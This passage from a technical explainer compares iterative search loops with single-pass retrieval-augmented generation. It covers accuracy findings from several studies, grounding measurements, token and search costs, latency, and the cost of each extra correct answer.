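A draft can stay the same and still be wrong, and repeated passages may only mean that the loop keeps sending similar queries. With labeled answers, the developer can check whether the loop stops too early or too late. For a sample of wrong answers, the developer can force two more searches and count how many become right. For right answers, the developer can use the saved drafts to count the searches made after the first correct one.

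## What experiments show about gains and costs

A loop and a single pass often differ in more than the retries. The loop may use a different model, search other sources or write longer answers, and any of these can raise accuracy on its own. In a fair test, both systems have the same model, retriever, documents and budget, and the single pass is a strong baseline with a reranker and a sensible number of passages.

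When testing a retry method, it is easy to forget to give the single attempt an equal token budget. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) raised the token limit for a model's first attempt at mathematics problems from 4,096 to 6,144, and accuracy rose by 9.0 points using an average of 447 more tokens. A limit of 8,192 added another 8.0 points, because more attempts finished before the cut-off. Anyone who tested a retry method only against the 4,096-token version would have credited it with gains that needed no retry.

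### The chemistry study

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,186 chemistry questions. The questions were drawn from research preprints, the PubChem database and Wikipedia, and each requires one to four facts in sequence. Each model answered with no passages, with ideal passages (only the paragraphs the question was based on), and in a loop with up to five searches.

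The loop first searches with the question itself and retrieves ten passages of about 220 words each. The model writes a partial answer stating what it has established, then either writes a new query or stops. It rereads all ten passages from the latest search and the best two from each earlier one. No separate grader checks the final answer, so the results are evidence about repeated searching and deciding when to stop, but not about grounding or answer checks.

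| Model | No passages | Ideal passages | Loop | Output tokens, ideal passages | Output tokens, loop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1% | 53.5% | 70.4% | 11 | 429 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 82.0% | 10 | 449 |
| Mistral Large | 32.3% | 72.6% | 75.3% | 14 | 513 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.0% | 72.5% | 82.3% | 573 | 3,671 |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 71.7% | 80.9% | 713 | 5,593 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 552 | 3,525 |
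| **Mean of all 11** | **37.2%** | **69.1%** | **80.9%** | **485** | **3,274** |

The search loop beat giving GPT-4o the ideal passages from the start, mostly because the loop made the model write out intermediate steps. Given the ideal passages, GPT-4o answered in about ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning. When Astaraki and colleagues told it to reason step by step over those passages, its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 78.1%, closing 85% of the gap to the loop's 82.0%.

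Astaraki and colleagues ran the same test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its extended thinking mode, and reasoning closed about 80% of the gap in both cases. The loop kept a lead of 2.9 to 3.9 points across the three set-ups. Claude without extended thinking did worse with the ideal passages than in the loop, even though it wrote more tokens (910 versus 715), so output length does not explain the lead. The researchers credit the gradual introduction of evidence, but the experiment does not rule out that the loop also found helpful passages outside the ideal set.

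Mistral Large scored only 2.7 points higher in the loop than with ideal passages. It was right only in the loop on 13.8% of all questions, but on about 11% it was right with ideal passages and wrong in the loop. Searching also led the models to miss an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly with no passages, from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large.

The study's biggest gap is that it never tested ordinary single-pass retrieval. Most developers are choosing between that and a loop, because they don't have the ideal passages. The first search returned ten passages, so answering from those would have been the natural baseline. Several newer models stopped after one or two searches on a substantial share of questions, so a good single pass might have come fairly close to 80.9%.

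### Where the chemistry loop failed

Astaraki and colleagues had a language model audit every run for specific failures. They measured the effect of most failures only on questions that each model could not answer without passages. The searches found nothing on at least one required fact for 16% of questions. Accuracy averaged 49.2% when this happened, compared with 77.9% when the searches found something on every required fact.

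Runs that fixed on a similar but wrong substance did worst, with 30.9% accuracy compared with 84.8% for the rest. The rate of this error ranged from 11% of questions for GPT-5 to 24% for Mistral Large. Models probably make it more often on harder questions, so it may not account for the whole difference in accuracy. Runs that stopped before they had enough evidence were 61.5% accurate, compared with 74.2% for runs that stopped at a suitable point. Runs that searched longer than necessary used more tokens but were almost as accurate (73.2%).

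In 87.3% of the wrong answers, the correct fact had appeared in the retrieved text. In one case, the passages mentioned both "uranium chemistry" and "actinide chemists", and the model answered "actinide chemistry" when the correct answer was the narrower field, uranium chemistry. For 58.6% of the chemistry errors, the searches had found every required fact, so a sixth search would have helped little. On MuSiQue, by contrast, Wei and colleagues found that an agent had failed to retrieve a required passage in about two thirds of its wrong answers.

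Running all the questions through the loop cost about $40 with DeepSeek R1, $60 to $80 with GPT-4o or GPT-5, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $140 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode. This is 3 to 12 cents per question. Mistral Large cost over $100 but had one of the lowest accuracy scores.

The loop wrote nearly seven times as many tokens as the models did with ideal passages, and reading adds many more tokens. Over five searches, the model reads 10, 12, 14, 16 and then 18 passages. These 70 passages contain roughly 20,000 tokens, compared with about 750 in the ideal passages for a four-fact question.

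### Simple questions gain little

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a fair test by running 35 methods with the same model (Llama 3.1 8B), the same keyword search and the same copy of Wikipedia. Each method was tested on 500 questions from each of six test sets, three with single-fact questions and three with multi-hop ones.

Most of the methods were simple uncertainty tests. The model answers from memory, and the system estimates the model's uncertainty and searches once if the estimate is high. Some estimates use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and others measure how much several sampled answers disagree. The more complex methods included IRCoT, Adaptive-RAG and DRAGIN, which, like FLARE, searches when the model's uncertainty about a token is high. The table shows averages of the published scores, which count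 an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer.

| Method | Single-fact accuracy | Model calls | Multi-hop accuracy | Model calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No retrieval | 41.9% | 1.0 | 23.7% | 1.0 |
| One retrieval for every question | 47.3% | 1.0 | 29.5% | 1.0 |
| Best uncertainty test | 49.7% | 1.7 | 30.1% | 2.0 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 47.0% | 1.8 | 33.6% | 4.5 |
| IRCoT | 45.1% | 2.7 | 34.3% | 4.0 |
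| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 4.3 | 34.0% | 5.7 |

IRCoT averaged 2.7 calls on single-fact questions and did worse than one plain retrieval, but it gained almost five points on multi-hop questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that uncertainty tests match the complex pipelines on multi-hop questions, but in their results the best test trails by about four points on average and by seven on 2Wiki. These figures also favor the tests, because they use whichever test scored best on each dataset. The call counts seem to leave out the extra sampled answers that some of the tests need.

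More calls did not guarantee a much higher score. The fullest version of Rowen, a method that looks for disagreement between languages and between models, made 80 calls per MuSiQue question and scored 10.2%, compared with 10.0% for a single retrieval.

Aghajani Asl and colleagues also held the retriever constant and used Llama 3 8B for nearly every method. They tested FAIR-RAG with caps of one to four rounds on 1,000 questions per dataset and used a language model to judge the answers.

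| | HotpotQA accuracy | Tokens per question | TriviaQA accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single-pass RAG | 59.8% | – | 79.5% | – |
| FAIR-RAG, one round | 62.8% | 9,787 | 82.1% | 9,572 |
| Two rounds | 68.9% | 14,332 | 83.7% | 12,071 |
| Three rounds | 69.7% | 17,281 | 83.9% | 14,003 |
| Four rounds | 69.7% | 20,299 | 83.7% | 15,186 |

The second round on HotpotQA used about 75,000 tokens for each extra correct answer. The third round used about 370,000, and its gain of only eight questions could be chance. On TriviaQA, where most questions need a single fact, the second round used about 156,000 tokens per extra correct answer.

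Part of FAIR-RAG's lead over single-pass RAG comes from differences other than retrying. Even with one round, FAIR-RAG splits the question into up to four queries and can use up to 20 passages, while single-pass RAG uses five passages and no reranker. Another loop, IRCoT, scored 48.8% on 2Wiki, higher than every version of FAIR-RAG.

Aghajani Asl and colleagues report that further rounds harmed TriviaQA answers, based on a judge that ranked the four versions of each answer and placed later versions lower. The accuracy scores in the table show no such harm. If many runs stopped after one round, the judge was often ranking answers that barely differed.

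People seem to notice the same division between simple and complex questions. Ran and colleagues had 20 participants try a single pass and a search loop, with an average of 17 queries each. The two systems got similar ratings overall, but the loop handled complex, multi-part questions better, and the single pass answered simple ones more concisely. The team then built a system that classifies each question and runs the loop only for complex ones.

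### Comparisons at equal budgets

*Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) compared two systems under the same token limits on 1,000 questions, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. One retrieves text and calls the model once to answer. The other plans its search, drafts an answer, checks it and repairs it if the check fails.

With 1,000 tokens, the single call scored 18.0%, while the checked system scored 0.1% because planning used nearly its whole budget. At 1,500 tokens, the checked system led 24.0% to 20.6%. Both kept improving with more tokens, and the single call reached about 40% at 42,000. The lead at 1,500 tokens is good evidence that the benefit of added structure can outweigh the tokens it uses, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the check and how much from planning the search.

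*Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) found reliable gains up to about three searches. On HotpotQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70.2% with one search and 86.1% with two. A smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, scored 75.3% with planning and unlimited searches, which is better than o4-mini with one search but worse than o4-mini with two. Of the individual components, combining keyword and embedding search with a reranker gave the most consistent improvement, and a single-pass system can use this combination too.

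Much larger gains are usually measured against a weak baseline. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that can search a company's files, look for phrases within a document and open it at a chosen line. On BRIGHT, a set of hard search questions, its recall for the top-ranked document was 49.6%, nearly six times the 8.4% for one search with the same company search engine. But that engine trades retrieval quality for speed and scale, and the best embedding model reached 27.8% in one search. The system used 2.6 times as many tokens as its own single search.

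On 150 questions about company filings, Suresh and colleagues' system answered 92.0% correctly with GPT-5-mini, three questions fewer than the same model given the right pages. The system used 7.8 times as many tokens as a single search. The filings average 140 pages, and navigating within them may have mattered more than searching again. The paper reports 24.2% for traditional RAG, but no whole number of correct answers out of 150 gives that percentage, so it may come from a different set-up. A customer-support test has a more useful baseline, a single embedding search. With GPT-5-mini writing the answers in both cases, the agent scored 0.96 for factuality and the single search scored 0.85.

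Trained search agents are hard to compare with a single pass. Luo's one-search score for Search-R1, for example, comes from an agent cut off partway through its learned process, not from a model trained to answer after one search. The retriever also affects results. *Agentic-R* (2026) trained a retriever for search agents that, when used with the team's own agent, beat REPLUG, a retriever made for ordinary RAG, by about three points on multi-hop questions and two on single-hop ones.

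### Whether loops improve grounding

Few comparisons measure grounding separately from accuracy. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a research assistant on about 200 questions and measured the share of each answer's claims that were supported by the passages the system had retrieved. With one Qwen model, the share rose from 0.29 for single-pass RAG to 0.63 for the agent, and with another it rose from 0.28 to 0.54.

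The agent had an advantage because it could retrieve more text, which gave each claim more chances of a match. But the judge's method also lowered the agent's score, because it gave no credit to claims that needed two passages together, and these were common in the agent's answers. Taken at face value, the scores mean that more than a third of the agent's claims were unsupported. The two Qwen models differed only on grounding, so an accuracy test alone would not have shown the difference.

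*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that grading raised the lowest grounding score for any question from 0.714 to 0.812. That minimum depends on a single question, so it could easily change, though a developer may care more about the worst answers than the average. The same grader, which judged each passage alone, rejected 13 or 14 of every 15 passages on multi-hop questions. Removing the grading steps improved the ranking of search results by 0.021 NDCG. Grading can therefore keep answers close to the evidence while discarding evidence that a complete answer needs.

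*Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined Search-R1 and a similar agent and found that gains in answer accuracy did not guarantee that the reasoning followed from the retrieved text. The paper proposed rewarding grounded reasoning as well as correct answers during training. Compared with Search-R1, this made the reasoning about 14% more faithful to the retrieved text and also raised accuracy.

Mishra and colleagues warn that a loop can also reinforce its own unsupported claims from round to round. A final grounding check catches these claims only if it compares the answer with the original passages rather than the loop's own notes.

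### What goes into the bill

The cost of one question is

C = Σ [ c_in · (u + κv) + c_out · w ] + c_s · s

where the sum runs over the model calls. In each call, u is the number of new input tokens, v the number that the provider has cached from an earlier call, and w the number of output tokens. The prices per token are c_in and c_out, κ is the fraction of the normal price charged for cached input, s is the number of searches and c_s the fee for each.

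Suppose a single pass reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200. Ferrazzi and colleagues measured 3.3 times the input and 1.9 times the output for their agent, so at those ratios an agent would read 6,600 tokens and write 380. Xie and colleagues' prices, for example, are $0.15 per million input tokens, $0.60 per million output tokens, and $5 per 1,000 searches.

| Cost of 1,000 questions | Single pass | Loop | Ratio |
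|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Own document collection, no search fee | $0.42 | $1.22 | 2.9 |
| The same, with half the loop's input cached at a tenth of the price | $0.42 | $0.77 | 1.8 |
| Paid web search, loop searches once | $5.42 | $6.22 | 1.1 |
| Paid web search, loop searches twice | $5.42 | $11.22 | 2.1 |

With paid search and a cheap model, grading costs almost nothing, while a second search doubles the total cost. With a private collection, processing the passages again is the main expense. Caching helps only if two prompts begin with the same text, so the question and passages should come first and each grader's instructions last. Grader prompts commonly start with their instructions, which prevents them from reusing the passages cached in the previous call.

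Calls that run in parallel add to the bill but hardly to the waiting time. *RAGMark* (2026) timed each stage for an 8B Llama 3 model on data-centre hardware. With ten passages, a single pass took 322 milliseconds to produce its first token and 204 to write the rest. Two rounds of searching and answering took 1,541 milliseconds for the same stages, nearly three times as long. Most of this time went to the first round's draft, which the model was prompted to expand. Finding the passages took under 35 milliseconds per search, though a web search would take far longer.

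The difference is even larger in how long the user waits for the first word. A single pass can show the answer as the model writes it, but a loop can't show its answer until the last round. In *RAGMark*'s test, this raised the wait from about a third of a second to over 1.4 seconds. A grounding check would add to the wait, since the grader needs a finished answer.

Averages also don't show how slow the slowest runs are. In the chemistry study, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast wrote more than twice as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones, and their output length varied widely even among questions of similar difficulty. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 wrote nearly the same amount every time. A developer who has promised a maximum response time should check the slowest few percent of runs as well as the mean.

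### The price of an extra correct answer

If a loop costs m times as much as a single pass and raises accuracy by Δ, each extra correct answer costs

(m − 1) / Δ

single passes. Take 1,000 questions, an increase in accuracy from 70% to 74%, and a loop at 3.3 times the cost. The loop gives 40 more correct answers for the price of 2,300 additional single passes, so each one costs 57.5 passes. If a pass costs one cent, that is 58 cents, which is cheap for a question about a contract and expensive for a trivia game. An average such as tokens per correctness would hide this figure.

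The estimate has a wide margin of error. If the loop fixed 60 answers and spoiled 20, the 95% range for the net gain is roughly 23 to 57 answers, so each additional correct answer takes 40 to 102 passes.

Running the loop only where it helps changes the result much more. Suppose 300 of the questions are multi-hop and all of the gain comes from them. Sending only those to the loop takes 690 additional passes, or about 17 for each extra correct answer, plus the compute for the classifier. The saving depends on the classifier's accuracy, since any multi-hop question it labels as simple can't get a second search.

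The money spent on the loop could instead improve the single pass. The next table shows how much each change must raise accuracy to be as good a buy as the loop. It uses the token prices and the 2,000-token example from above, with no search fee. The reranker's 5% is an assumption.

| Change to the single pass | Relative cost | Gain needed to match the loop |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add a reranker | 1.05 | 0.1 points |
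| Write 400 tokens of reasoning before the answer | 1.6 | 1.0 points |
| Read 2,000 more tokens of passages | 1.7 | 1.2 points |
| Use a model at 3.3 times the price | 3.3 | 4.0 points |
| Use a model at ten times the price | 10 | 15.7 points |

Reranking is the easiest step to justify and may even save more time and energy than it uses. In *RAGMark*, reranking ten passages and keeping only the best took 24 milliseconds but left the generator with less text to process. The generator's time to first token fell by 49% and its energy use by 52%, with almost no change in answer quality. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest adding a reranker to agents as well.

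Written reasoning is the next thing to try with a model that does not already reason before it answers. In the chemistry study, it raised accuracy by 10 to 22 points when models were given the ideal passages. The gain would probably be smaller with real search results, which contain more noise, but one point would be enough here.

The evidence on whether reading more passages helps is mixed. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example in which a system with 10,000 tokens of context misidentified which of two search methods performed better. With 30,000 tokens, the context included the actual comparison, and the system answered correctly without a retry. Larger budgets usually helped on average in that work, though not on every question. In *RAGMark*, answer quality levelled off after three passages, and going from five to ten increased the 8B model's energy use by 81%.

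A stronger model can be the better choice when a weaker one would need several retries to match it. *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems, without search. Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.0% with its normal token budget, 92.5% with five times that budget, and 82.0% with ten times, as failed attempts filled its context. GPT-4o scored 86.5% in one call. Qwen needed at least three times its normal budget to match that score.

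A stronger model does not always help within a loop. Aghajani Asl and colleagues replaced the 8B model with larger ones for the harder steps of FAIR-RAG. With three rounds, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 69.4% on HotpotQA and rose from 83.9% to 84.7% on TriviaQA. In the chemistry loop, switching from DeepSeek R1 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 64 more correct answers for about $70, or $1.10 each.

It is cheaper to call the stronger model only after the weaker one fails. *Not All Tokens Are Equal* tested GPT-4o on 23 problems that the small model had got wrong. GPT-4o solved 73.9% of them from a clean prompt, but only 39.1% when the prompt included the small model's failed reasoning. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a retrieval loop should give the stronger model the question and passages without the rejected draft.
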